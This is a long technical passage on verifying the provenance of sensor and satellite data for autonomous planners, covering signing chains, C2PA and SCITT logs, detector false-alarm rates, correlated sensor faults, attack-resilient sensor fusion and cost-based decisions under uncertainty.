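The ground station receives the signal, strips off the transmission formatting and stores the raw detector counts, or Level 0 data. Calibration turns each count *n* into a brightness

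*L* = *gn* + *o*,

where the gain *g* and the offset *o* describe the detector. With *g* = 0.05 and *o* = −2, a count of 1,000 becomes 48. Detectors age, so engineers revise these constants, and reprocessing an old image with better constants changes its values again.

Orthorectification then corrects for terrain and viewing angle. A hilltop at height *h*, seen at an angle *θ* from the vertical, appears about *h* tan *θ* from its true map position. For a 500-metre hill seen at 10 degrees, the shift is 88 metres, which could put a road on the wrong side of a river. Software uses an elevation model to correct these shifts, and calculates each new pixel as a weighted average of several old ones. The provider cuts the result into tiles, and the reseller may adjust the colours and compress the files.

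Once a satellite image has been processed and cut into tiles, hardly any pixel has its original value, and each tile shows only a small part of the original scene. A hash can show that data has changed but not how, so verification of the satellite's signature fails in the same way whether someone corrected the image for terrain or erased a bridge from it.

### A signed statement for each step

The remedy is for each organisation to sign a statement about its own step:

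*sᵢ* = Sign(*kᵢ*, Hash(*xᵢ*₋₁) ∥ *fᵢ* ∥ Hash(*xᵢ*)),

where *xᵢ*₋₁ is the input, *fᵢ* describes the operation, *xᵢ* is the output and *kᵢ* is the organisation's private key. For the flood image, the statements might contain the following:

| Step | Input | Output | Details worth recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reception | Signed downlink | Level 0 data | Satellite, station, time |
| Calibration | Level 0 data | Calibrated image | Gains and offsets |
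| Orthorectification | Calibrated image | Map-aligned image | Elevation model, software version |
| Tiling | Map-aligned image | Tile | Position of the tile |
| Resale | Tile | Compressed tile | Colour and compression settings |

The agent hashes the tile it received and compares the result with the output hash in the last statement. It then works backwards through the statements, checking each signature and that each input hash equals the output hash of the step before it. If somebody replaced the image between two steps, the hashes don't match. The agent needs only the statements, not the intermediate images, so the satellite company can keep its raw data private.

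The signed statements show who takes responsibility for each change, but not whether the organisation performed the operation it named. A dishonest organisation could erase a bridge from an image and sign the result as "orthorectification". An auditor who has the input and the software can check for this by repeating the step. Even when the processing was honest, the hashes may differ because computers can round numbers differently. If they do, the auditor has to compare the pixels and allow a small tolerance.

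A zero-knowledge proof can show, without revealing the original image, that a particular operation turned it into another. Datta, Chen and Boneh demonstrated such proofs on photographs of about 30 megapixels in *VerITAS* (2024). A single high-resolution band of an image from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites has about 120 megapixels, and orthorectification is more complicated than the cropping and resizing that photographers need. For now, a buyer of satellite images mostly has to rely on an audit or on the reputation of whoever processed them.

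### What the standards record

Organisations need a shared vocabulary to exchange such statements. PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, provides one based on entities, activities and agents. In PROV's terms, the map-aligned image is an entity. An orthorectification activity *used* the calibrated image and the elevation model and *generated* the map-aligned image. The processing company is the agent *associated with* that activity. PROV works for any kind of data, including radar images and lidar point clouds, because it doesn't depend on what a file contains. However, PROV doesn't require a hash or a signature, so unless a system adds them, anyone who can edit the record can rewrite the history.

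The standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, attaches a signed history to the file itself. Each record in that history, called a manifest, contains assertions about how someone made or edited the file, a claim that lists those assertions, and a signature over the claim. The manifest also includes hashes of the content and the provenance data, so a change to either breaks the link between them, according to C2PA. Editing software that supports the standard adds a new manifest and keeps the earlier ones. In a valid manifest, the holder of a particular certificate vouches for the assertions about that exact file.

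Version 2.3 of C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification (January 2026) added support for live video, plain text and several other file types. The standard already covered TIFF, a common format for satellite images, including some radar images. Point clouds and many scientific products use formats that can't hold an embedded manifest. C2PA allows a separate manifest file for these, but a gateway or archive can easily lose it.

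The Copernicus Data Space Ecosystem, which distributes data from the European Union's Copernicus programme, keeps signed records called traces through a service designed for Earth observation. A trace records that a named service created, copied, deleted or withdrew a product with a particular hash. It can also list the products used to make a new one, linking Level 0 data to the calibrated and processed versions. The service accepts any file format, and its guidelines include the radar satellite Sentinel-1. Anyone can check a file without an account, but only authorised users with a certificate can register a trace.

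The links between products are useful even when nobody has tampered with anything. If engineers find that an image used faulty calibration data, they can mark the image as obsolete and trace every product that depends on it. A planner that stored a flood map made from that image could then learn that the source was defective. The planner has to query the service to find this out, because the service doesn't track who uses the data.

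ESA's *EO data provenance with KSI blockchain* (2020) describes an earlier prototype that used a blockchain to verify the integrity, time and origin of Earth observation products. The Copernicus service instead uses a central registry. The signatures protect individual traces from alteration, but users have to trust the registry's operator not to remove traces.

The evidence standards deal mainly with people and procedures. ISO/IEC 27037 (2012) gives guidelines for identifying, collecting, acquiring and preserving digital evidence. Its custody record shows who had access to the evidence, when, where and why, as well as who was responsible for any unavoidable change and the reason for it. For example, an investigator who has to switch on a crashed car's computer to copy its lidar log would record that switching it on changed some files.

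The Berkeley Protocol, first released in 2020 by the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, covers investigations that use public online material. It recommends saving the web address, the page, the media file, the time of collection and a hash. That record shows what was online when the investigator found it, but not the file's earlier history, so the protocol also recommends examining the source, the technical data and the content.

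| Record | What it asserts | Radar and point clouds | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROV | Which activities and agents produced a file, and from what | Yes | Research data systems |
| C2PA manifest | A certificate holder vouches for statements about a file | Some radar images directly, other formats through a separate manifest | Cameras and editing software |
| Copernicus trace | A named service created, copied, deleted or withdrew a product | Yes | In operation for Sentinel data |
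| ISO/IEC 27037 custody record | Who handled the evidence, when and why | Yes | Police and forensic laboratories |
| Berkeley Protocol record | What an investigator found online and how they saved it | Yes, if public | Human rights investigations |

### Deciding whose signature counts

Anyone can generate a key and sign a manifest, so a C2PA signature is useful only if the software checking it has a reason to trust the certificate. *Trust lists*, from the Adobe-led Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard, describes two lists that C2PA maintains. One contains the authorities that may issue signing certificates to approved products, and the other contains those that may issue time stamps.

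A product must pass C2PA's conformance programme to get a certificate under the main list. The programme had a soft launch in June 2025, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. Applicants sign a legal agreement and submit evidence such as diagrams and documentation, and C2PA says it vets the products. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) adds that the programme was starting with two levels of assurance and that, to launch quickly, first-phase applicants would assert for themselves that they met the requirements. An early listing was therefore stronger evidence of a company's legal commitment than of independent testing.

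C2PA also had to deal with files signed before the programme existed. It froze the older interim list of certificates on 1 January 2026. Content signed while one of those certificates was valid still counts as valid under the old rules, but C2PA encourages software makers to display it differently. A planner that only distinguishes "signed" from "unsigned" would treat a certificate from the interim list the same as one from an approved product.

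### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

A public log makes it harder for a processor to sign one history for a customer and a different one for a court. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes the Internet Engineering Task Force's design for such logs, known as SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). The paper compares registering a statement to having it notarised. The log's operator checks the signature and any other conditions it has published, adds the statement to the log and returns a signed receipt. Anyone who trusts the operator's key can verify the receipt offline.

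Many logs use a Merkle tree. The log hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair:

parent = Hash(left ∥ right).

The log hashes each record, then combines neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until a single hash, the root, remains. Changing any record changes the root. To prove that a record is in the tree, the log supplies the neighbouring hash at each level. The verifier hashes the record, combines the result with each supplied hash in turn, and compares the final result with the signed root.

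Each level halves the number of hashes, so a log of 1,048,576 records, or 2²⁰, has 20 levels. A proof therefore takes 20 hashes. SHA-256 produces 32 bytes each time, so the proof is

20 × 32 = 640 bytes.

Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to each proof. The Copernicus Data Space Ecosystem (2025) published more than 34 million new Sentinel products in 2024. A log with one record for each would need at most 26 hashes, or 832 bytes, per proof. If a provider uses the same structure for an image divided into 1,024 tiles and signs the root hash, a buyer can check a single tile with 10 hashes and doesn't need the other 1,023 tiles.

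Some logs also supply consistency proofs, which show that the current tree contains everything in an earlier one, in the same order. Anyone who saved an old root can then detect a deleted or rewritten record. This works only if people save and compare roots, because a dishonest operator could otherwise maintain two trees and show each to a different audience.

A log can't show that a registered statement is true. Birkholz and colleagues write that registration only proves that an issuer produced the statement. It also can't show that the record is complete, because issuers can decline to register some statements. If a satellite company never registers the image that shows a flooded depot, every proof in the log still succeeds. The order of entries may also differ from the order of signing, and a log that holds only hashes can't restore a deleted image.

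SCITT accepts statements about any kind of data, and issuers can sign a hash when the data is too large or too sensitive to send. A lidar recording would therefore fit. Birkholz and colleagues limit their examples to software for simplicity. A standard web interface for the logs, IETF's *SCRAPI* (2026), was still a draft in May. The closest precedent in wide use is Certificate Transparency, which logs website certificates.

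### Cameras that sign what they capture

All these records start with a signature, ideally from the sensor itself. Camera makers have gone further with this than most makers of industrial sensors. In May, Canon (2026) introduced a system that issues certificates, adds trusted time stamps and manages provenance records for news organisations that use two of its professional cameras. Sony sells a signing licence for $24.99 a year through its *Camera Authenticity Solution*. As of December 2026, it covers still images but not video.

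Apple's approach resembles the chain for satellite images. According to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026), a camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro signs the pixel data at the sensor. Apple's cloud servers then develop the picture, and Apple signs the result. A viewer has to trust Apple's servers but not the photo software on the phone.

A photograph of a screen is a problem for all of them. Someone could display a synthetic image on a good monitor and photograph it, and the camera would correctly sign what its sensor recorded. Developers discussing Apple's design raised this objection. Sony's cameras record extra information at capture that lets Sony's service check whether the subject was three-dimensional. This helps detect photographs of screens, but not scenes staged with real objects. Sony states that its service verifies how a photo was created, not whether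 claims about what it shows are true.

A signing camera can fail completely without anyone stealing a key, as happened with Nikon's Z6III. Nikon announced its first provenance function, for that camera, in August 2025. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack showed that the camera would sign an image taken by a different, uncertified camera. He later obtained a valid signature for an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. Nikon had wrongly assumed that the camera would sign only what its own sensor had just captured.

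Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September, eight days after releasing the function, and suspended the service. It then revoked every certificate it had issued. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) quotes an email in which the company told users that their images' credentials were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* also reported the revocation. Photographers who had used the function honestly lost their evidence too, because nothing in the signatures distinguished their pictures from the pug image.

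The false images still passed verification after Nikon revoked its certificates. PetaPixel reported that the available checking tools didn't look for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack forced them to check, his images failed. He also showed that other verification sites still accepted the images, according to heise online's *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle*. Nikon couldn't change other organisations' software, so a planner that relies on signed images has to check revocation itself. Nearly a year later, on 25 August 2026, Nikon's service was still disabled, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

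Provenance can also disappear without any attack. A screenshot contains none of the original file's metadata, and many websites remove metadata when they process an upload. Satellite images often lose it when software converts them into small map tiles. C2PA partly addresses this with a watermark or a fingerprint (a compact description of how an image looks), which software can use to find the missing manifest in a database. A watermark can survive compression that would change the file's hash, but the match is only approximate, so someone could make a small but important change, such as removing one bridge, and still retrieve the original image's manifest. The user then has to compare the two versions.

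A registry like Copernicus's stores the record outside the file, so the record can still be found after the metadata is stripped, as long as the hashed bytes are unchanged. If a reseller compresses the tile, the hash changes and the lookup finds nothing. The reseller has to register its own version to keep the chain intact.

### Synthetic satellite images and their detection

In 2021 Zhao, Zhang and colleagues drew attention to synthetic satellite images with *Deep fake geography?* They trained a generative network to draw one city's street layout in the visual style of another, producing images of Tacoma, Washington, with buildings and vegetation like those of Seattle or Beijing. They then built a detector that used differences in colour, texture and fine repeating patterns. It worked well on their own images, but those came from a single type of generator, which later models have long surpassed.

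Detectors of AI-generated images often fail when a new generator appears. Ojha, Li and Lee explained one reason in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (2023). They examined a detector trained on images from one generative adversarial network, an older kind of image generator. It had learned to recognize the traces left by that kind of generator and classify everything else as real, including many images from newer diffusion models, which leave different traces. Ojha and colleagues got much better results on unseen generators by using features from a large network not trained to detect fakes. They tested mainly ordinary pictures, not calibrated satellite data, and orthorectification and compression could weaken the traces further.

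Even a detector that works well raises many false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose one in 10,000 of 34 million satellite images is fake. A detector that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine images would raise

3,060 correct alarms and about 340,000 false ones.

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. Such a detector might help an analyst choose which images to examine first, but a planner that discarded every flagged image would mostly discard good data.

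A genuine satellite image can also deceive if its date is false. After the downing of flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, Russia's defence ministry published satellite images that it said showed Ukrainian missile launchers on particular days in July. The investigative group Bellingcat compared fields and vegetation in them with other satellite images and concluded in 2015 that the pictures were weeks older than the ministry claimed. A detector of synthetic images would probably miss a false date on a genuine image, but a signature covering both the pixels and the date would expose the change.

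The war in Ukraine has since changed how some broadcasters think about provenance. Kodera (2026), writing about disinformation there for the Japanese news site ITmedia, argues that C2PA, which people first hoped would expose fakes, may now be most useful for proving that real footage is real, because generated video can be indistinguishable from it. The same argument applies to satellite images, since a signature made at capture doesn't depend on how good fakes have become, while a detector has to keep up with every new generator.

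### Should missing credentials count against an image?

If genuine images increasingly have signed histories, an image without one might seem suspicious. That suspicion is reasonable, because if missing credentials have no consequences, anyone with a false image can avoid the check by removing its metadata. For SCITT, Birkholz and colleagues say that users should not accept signed statements without a receipt from a log they trust.

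The opposing argument is that most people who take genuine images have no credentials to show. C2PA's *Content Credentials* makes adoption voluntary. Older cameras can't sign images, manufacturers may charge for signing on newer ones, and websites remove metadata without users' permission. In *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* (2019), the human rights organisation WITNESS warned that people might disbelieve witnesses who lack the right equipment or can't safely attach information about themselves to a video. Photographers can also lose their credentials through no fault of their own, as Nikon's customers did.

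Both positions can be right because the evidence depends on how often genuine images from a given source have credentials. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

*R* = P(missing | fake) / P(missing | genuine).

If every fake lacks valid credentials and only 2% of genuine images on a social network have them, *R* = 1/0.98, or about 1.02, so missing credentials are almost no evidence that an image is fake. On the same assumption, if a satellite company successfully signs 99.9% of its deliveries, *R* = 1/0.001 = 1,000, and a missing signature is a serious warning. The Nikon case shows that fakes sometimes do have valid credentials. This lowers *R* somewhat, but the difference between the two sources matters far more.

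The relief agent could therefore reasonably treat an unsigned tile from its contracted supplier as suspect but still consider a resident's unsigned phone photo of a collapsed bridge. The photo might be false, but ignoring it could send a truck towards a collapsed bridge, so checking it against another source is worth the delay.

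## Agreement between sensors as evidence

Comparing a reading with another sensor's can sometimes show that it is true, which a signature can't do. In Paris, the spike at the airport thermometer stood out because no other weather station in the area recorded it. The comparison is useful only if the sensors are unlikely to go wrong together. Two satellite navigation receivers on the same mast pick up the same signals, so spoofing can give both of them the same false position. Their agreement is therefore hardly any evidence that the position is right, though it is good evidence that neither receiver is broken.

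### What a second alarm adds

Suppose that one journey in 10,000 involves spoofing. A detector catches 99% of the spoofed journeys and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the others. In a million journeys, it catches 99 of the 100 spoofed ones and raises about 1,000 false alarms. The probability that a given alarm means spoofing is therefore

99/(99 + 1,000) ≈ 9%.

Now add a second detector with the same error rates, whose mistakes are independent of the first one's. It confirms about 98 of the 99 correct alarms but only about one of the 1,000 false ones. When both detectors raise an alarm, the probability of spoofing is

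98/(98 + 1) ≈ 99%.

If the second detector always repeats the first, perhaps because both run the same software on the same antenna's signal, it confirms all 99 correct alarms and all 1,000 false ones, so the probability that an alarm is correct stays at 9%.

Most real pairs of detectors are only partly independent. If reflections from buildings make the second detector repeat 10% of the first one's false alarms, it confirms 98 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so the probability of spoofing when both raise an alarm is about 50%. Assuming full independence would have put it at 99%.

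Recordings of ordinary driving can show how often two detectors raise false alarms together, but not how often an adversary could deceive both. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) discusses this problem in a check that compares messages from other road users with data from a car's own sensors. The check works against an attacker who spoofs satellite navigation without tampering with the lidar and radar, but fails if the attacker can also falsify the sensors that would contradict the message. The paper recommends either hardware-based attestation of the sensors or sensors with independent attack surfaces, so that an attack on one doesn't also work on the other.

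### Causes that sensors share

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 stalled during a check flight near Perpignan, France, and crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board. It had three sensors measuring its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. According to Flight Safety Foundation's account of the official investigation, somebody had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier without shielding the sensors properly. Water got into at least two of them, froze at altitude and locked them at 4.2 and 3.7 degrees, both normal values for cruising.

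The crew then slowed the aircraft to test its automatic stall protection. The protection never activated, because the two frozen sensors couldn't register the rising angle. Only the third sensor triggered a stall warning. The investigators also cited the low altitude and the crew's lack of training for such flights. A majority vote among the three sensors would have favoured the two frozen ones, which agreed to within half a degree.

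Ice also blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. According to Flight Safety Foundation, the flight control system rejected the unreliable data and disengaged the autopilot. Detecting the fault didn't prevent the crash, but a shared fault is easier to detect when it produces implausible or conflicting readings than when the readings match and look normal.

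Sensors on a vehicle can share much more than the weather:

| What the sensors share | How they can be wrong together | A more independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | False satellite time shifts the timestamps of both | A sensor with its own clock |
| Map | Lidar and camera software both place the car using the same outdated map | Wheel and inertial sensors |
| Supplier | Two lidars run the same faulty or malicious firmware | A lidar from another maker |
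| Physical principle | Low sun dazzles both cameras | Radar |
| Maintenance | One mistake affects every sensor serviced that day | A sensor serviced at another time |

### Combining intervals

If sensors do fail independently, a simple method can combine their readings safely. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) treats each reading as an interval instead of a single number. A thermometer that reads 11 degrees and is accurate to within one degree gives [10, 12]. If at most *f* of *n* sensors are faulty, the true value must lie in at least *n* − *f* of the intervals. The method returns the range from the smallest to the largest value that meets this condition.

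If three sensors report the intervals [10, 12], [11, 13] and [20, 22], and at most one sensor is faulty, the true value must lie in at least two of the intervals. Only values from 11 to 12 do, so the result is [11, 12]. The interval [20, 22] doesn't overlap this result, so the sensor that produced it must be faulty. In *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, Rushby (2002) used proof-checking software to verify that the result always contains the true value if no more than *f* sensors are faulty.

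If two of the three sensors collude, that condition fails and the proof no longer applies. For example, if the true temperature is 11 degrees and the colluding sensors report [20, 22] and [21, 23], the method returns [21, 22] and flags the correct sensor as faulty.

A single faulty sensor can make the result less precise. Given good readings of [10, 12] and [11, 13] and a useless reading of [0, 100], Marzullo's method returns [10, 13], which is wider than either good reading. The result is guaranteed to be at least as precise as some correct sensor only if fewer than a third of the sensors are faulty, so tolerating one fault requires four sensors. *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) simulated ten sensors, with one to seven of them faulty, and found that Marzullo's method performed well when no more than a third were faulty.

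A small change in one sensor's interval can also make the result jump. If the third sensor moves from [13.1, 15.1] to [12.9, 14.9], it overlaps [11, 13], and the result widens from [11, 12] to [11, 13]. Rushby warns that such a jump could pass through the control software and jolt the machine. A later method by Schmid and Schossmaier avoids this by returning [11, 13] in both cases, which is less precise but steadier.

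Past readings can narrow the interval further. If a car was travelling at 10 to 11 metres per second a moment ago and can't have changed speed by more than 1 metre per second since, its speed must now be between 9 and 12. In *Attack-resilient sensor fusion for safety-critical cyber-physical systems*, Ivanov, Pajic and Lee (2016) showed that using past readings never made their results less precise and often made them much more precise. They tested the method in simulation and on a ground robot.

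### Why the limit is just under half

Marzullo's method compares sensors that measure the same quantity. Secure state estimation also works with sensors that measure different ones, such as position and speed, by using a model of how the system moves. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, described the system as

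**x**(*t* + 1) = **Ax**(*t*), **y**(*t*) = **Cx**(*t*) + **e**(*t*).

Here **x** is the true state, **A** describes how it changes, **y** contains the readings and **C** relates them to the state. The vector **e** contains whatever an adversary has added to the readings. Its entries can be of any size for attacked sensors and are zero for the rest.

With *p* sensors, the largest number of attacked sensors from which any method can always recover the true state is

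⌈*p*/2⌉ − 1,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. That is one sensor out of three, three out of seven or four out of ten. If half the sensors are false, they can support a different state just as well as the honest half supports the true one. Fawzi and colleagues proved that almost all linear systems reach this maximum once there are as many rounds of readings as state variables.

The proof assumes an exact model, no measurement noise and an adversary who attacks the same sensors throughout. The best method for recovering the state looks for the smallest set of attacked sensors that would explain the readings, which can take too long to be practical when there are many sensors. Fawzi and colleagues therefore propose a faster method that may tolerate fewer attacked sensors. *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) sets a maximum number of attacked sensors and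 compares the readings within every group that leaves out that many. With seven sensors and up to three attacked, there are 35 such groups of four.

Detecting an attack is easier than correcting for it. *Linear system security* (2017) gives an example with seven sensors, where an adversary must control at least five to remain undetected but only three to prevent a unique correction. With three or four attacked sensors, a planner could therefore detect the attack but not determine the true state. Detection alone may be enough for a vehicle that can stop safely, but not for an aircraft that has to keep flying.

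All these limits are on the number of corrupted sensors, but one successful attack may corrupt several. If four of a car's seven sensors run firmware from the same supplier, one malicious update can corrupt all four, which exceeds the limit of three.

### Errors that fit the model

Many systems check their sensors against a model of the whole system. For example, the control centre of a power grid estimates the grid's state from its meters, then calculates what each meter should read in that state. The differences between the actual and calculated readings are called residuals. If the residuals overall exceed a limit, the control centre assumes that some measurements are bad. It sets the limit so that the rate of false alarms is acceptable.

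*False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) proved that errors consistent with the system model leave the residuals unchanged. The meter readings still agree with each other, but they describe a state that the grid isn't in. The residual test assumes that bad measurements produce large residuals, which is reasonable for broken meters but not for coordinated false readings. A fully spoofed satellite receiver has the same problem, since its false signals all agree.

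In simulations of a grid with 1,122 meters, an adversary usually needed to control only ten to introduce a chosen error into one part of the estimate. The adversary would also need to know the grid's configuration, which Liu and colleagues say is generally hard to obtain. They used a simplified linear model, so the exact result may not apply to the more detailed models that some operators use.

The result also indicates which meters to protect. If a subset of the meters is enough to determine the state of the grid, and nobody can falsify that subset, any false state must conflict with at least one protected meter, although measurement noise could hide a small conflict. The subset needs at least as many meters as there are unknowns. The simulated grid has about 300 unknowns, so protecting a little over a quarter of its meters could be enough. The location of the protected meters also matters,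 because 300 meters crowded into one region could leave another region undetermined.

The same reasoning applies to a satellite navigation receiver, which has to solve for three position coordinates and its clock error. Four authenticated ranges to satellites in suitable directions determine these unknowns, and the receiver can use them to check its other ranges. In both cases, the protected measurements have to be correct as well as authentic.

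### Experiments with falsified sensors

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the world, but it doesn't necessarily compare them. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five programs that combine camera and radar data. They altered recorded data from one sensor at a time and left the other intact.

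Blurring or distorting the camera images cut the accuracy score of the two object detectors by up to a quarter. Removing radar points, adding false ones or changing their distances cut it by at most 8%. The camera attacks had a larger effect on the other three programs, which estimate depth. The mildest version of one motion blur raised the average error of the worst program by 251% and that of another by less than 50%.

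Zhou and colleagues explain that false radar data has little effect because the detectors commonly find objects in the camera image first and then keep only the radar points that match them. Radar used this way can't be relied on to correct a false camera image. The figures also depend on the attacks chosen, since there is no common scale for comparing a blurred image with missing radar points.

Other systems depend too heavily on lidar. In the trials with a compromised lidar, the vehicle hit a real obstacle even though its cameras were working.

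In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) inserted a matching phantom car or pedestrian into the camera and lidar data of 400 recorded scenes, and the perception software accepted it in 342 of them (85.5%). This doesn't show how much the agreement between sensors contributed, because Khan and Hasan didn't test false lidar data without the matching image. The detector they used, PointPillars, was originally designed for lidar alone and might have accepted many of the phantoms anyway. They also altered the data in software, so the success rate doesn't show how often an attack on real sensors would work.

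Evidence on inertial sensors is mixed. They worked well in ISD-SLAM, Nagata and colleagues' lidar defence. But *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, reports that adversaries can defeat satellite-spoofing detectors based on inertial sensors. Those detectors rely on the adversary being unable to match the false positions to the vehicle's actual motion. The survey also describes a study in which 82% of attempts to make a vehicle leave the road succeeded. Acceleration and high speed made the spoofing more effective.

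A camera can add information that inertial sensors lack. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) uses a model that interprets images together with speed, acceleration and turning rate. If these inputs indicate that the car is going straight while its satellite positions show a turn, the system reports spoofing. The team tested it on drives recorded in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, with false positions added afterwards. To save computing power, the system runs the model only when the motion data suggests a change of manoeuvre, so the camera check isn't fully independent of the motion sensors.

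### False alarms

Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Khan and Hasan measured false alarms, because they studied how false data affects perception rather than how well a separate check detects it.

Even a low false-alarm rate can matter, because a vehicle repeats its checks constantly. A check that runs ten times a second and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce

10 × 3,600 × 0.001 = 36 false alarms an hour.

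If each error were independent of the last, acting only on three alarms in a row would reduce false alarms to about one every three years of continuous driving. In practice, a wet road or a reflective building can disturb a sensor for several seconds, so consecutive alarms often have the same cause.

In *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems in the Presence of Transient Sensor Faults*, Park, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) present a method meant to distinguish temporary sensor faults from attacks. It uses a model of the temporary faults expected from each sensor, compares the sensors in pairs, and reports an attack when the inconsistencies exceed what those faults could explain. They evaluated it on data from an unmanned ground vehicle. An adversary who imitates temporary faults can still avoid detection, but has less freedom to mislead the vehicle.

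### Comparing satellite images from different providers

The relief agent from the earlier flood example might buy a second image to check whether a bridge is still standing. If both companies resell the same satellite's picture, the second purchase adds almost nothing. Images from different satellites can also share errors if the companies use the same elevation model. Where that model is wrong by 50 metres, an image taken at 10 degrees from the vertical shifts the ground by about

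50 × tan 10° ≈ 9 metres.

Two satellites imaging from the same direction and angle would show the same shift, so the agent might take their agreement as confirming the wrong position.

A radar image is a more independent check on an optical image than a second optical image would be. Radar provides its own illumination and works at night and through cloud, and editing an optical image doesn't change the radar image. The European Union's Copernicus programme offers both, but it distributes them through the same system, so an intruder there might be able to alter both. Using an image from another organisation's archive would reduce that risk.

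Disagreement between satellite images is hard to interpret. If one image shows a bridge and a later one does not, the bridge may have collapsed between the two passes, or it may be too narrow to appear in the later image's 10-metre pixels. Few published studies seem to measure how often comparisons between providers detect a falsified image or wrongly reject a genuine one.

Provenance records can at least show whether two images are separate observations. If their signed histories lead back to the same Level 0 data, the agent should count them as one observation, even if different companies sell them. If the histories also list the elevation model and processing software, the agent can look for errors that separate observations might share.

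## Choosing an action when the origin of the data is uncertain

Checks on a reading can change the estimated probability that it is false, but the planner still has to act, often before it is clear whether the reading is true. It can do more than accept or reject the reading.

| Response | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Use the data | A drone keeps flying on its satellite position | Any error takes full effect |
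| Discount it | A car gives the position less weight | Part of a large error still gets through |
| Seek another source | A ship takes a radar bearing on the coast | It takes time, and the second source may share the fault |
| Slow down | A car halves its speed | Traffic behind may not expect it |
| Fall back to a degraded mode | An aircraft navigates by ground beacons | Somebody has to have built and maintained the backup |
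| Hand over to a person | A robotaxi asks a remote operator | The person needs time and information |
| Stop | A delivery robot halts on the pavement | Some vehicles can't stop safely |

Discounting works better against noise than against deception. Suppose a car combines a satellite position, accurate to 3 metres, with an inertial estimate accurate to 6 metres. The usual weight for the satellite position is

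6²/(3² + 6²) = 80%,

so a false displacement of 500 metres moves the combined estimate by 400 metres. If the car treats the satellite position as accurate only to 30 metres, the weight falls to about 4% and the estimate moves by 19 metres. That is much better, but the car is still off the road.

Slowing down is useful because braking distance is proportional to the square of speed. A car that needs 45 metres to stop from 25 metres per second needs only 11 metres from half that speed, and driving slower also gives it more time to collect evidence.

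The right choice depends on the planned action as well as the data. A drone whose position data is doubtful can usually continue towards its destination, since it can still turn around, but it can't take back a parcel it has dropped into a river, so it makes sense to require stronger evidence for the drop than for the flight. A single trust threshold for all actions will be too strict for some and too lax for others.

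### A drone with a doubtful position

In a hypothetical case, there is a 2% chance that a drone's satellite position is false. Carrying on with a false position leads to a loss of 10,000, and turning back costs 100. The drone can also make a check that costs 20, catches 90% of false positions and never raises a false alarm. It turns back if the check fails and carries on if it passes. The expected costs are:

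- Carry on: 0.02 × 10,000 = 200
- Turn back: 100
- Check first: 20 + 0.02 × (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10,000) = 41.8

If the chance of a false position is *p*, the expected loss is 10,000*p* for carrying on, 100 for turning back and 20 + 1,090*p* for checking. Checking has the lowest expected loss when *p* is between 20/8,910 (about 0.22%) and 80/1,090 (about 7.3%). Carrying on is better below this range because the check adds more loss than it prevents, and turning back is better above it because the loss from false positions that the check misses is too high.

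A passed check lowers the chance of a false position from 2% to 0.002/0.982, or about 0.20%. That is just under the lower limit, so a second check with the same cost and accuracy wouldn't be worth making, even if its errors were independent of the first one's.

The next table keeps the 2% and changes only the size of the loss.

| Loss if the position is false | Carry on | Check first | Turn back | Cheapest |
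|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 23.8 | 100 | Carry on |
| 10,000 | 200 | 41.8 | 100 | Check first |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 221.8 | 100 | Turn back |

The evidence about the position is the same in every row, yet each row has a different best action.

The original result is sensitive to how many false positions the check catches. If the check caught fewer than about 61% of them, turning back would be the better choice. False alarms matter much less here, because each one causes only an unnecessary return. The check would still be worth making if it wrongly flagged half of all genuine positions. False alarms would matter far more for a vehicle that brakes hard at every alarm.

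There is also an unstated assumption that the drone can turn back without a reliable position. If it needs the same satellite signals to navigate home, the loss from turning back may be far greater than 100.

### An adversary who chooses when to attack

The model gives every flight the same chance of being spoofed, but an adversary can choose which flights to spoof. Suppose 2% of all flights are spoofed, all of them among the 5% that carry valuable cargo. The chance of spoofing is then 0.02/0.05 = 40% on those flights and zero on the rest. A planner that used the 2% average would make an unnecessary check on most flights and, on the valuable ones, rely on a check when it should turn back.

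The adversary may also learn how the check detects spoofing. If the check's detection rate then falls from 90% to 50%, checking first has an expected loss of 121 at the original 2%, so turning back becomes the better choice. The manufacturer's tests would still show 90%, because they used spoofing that wasn't designed to evade the check.

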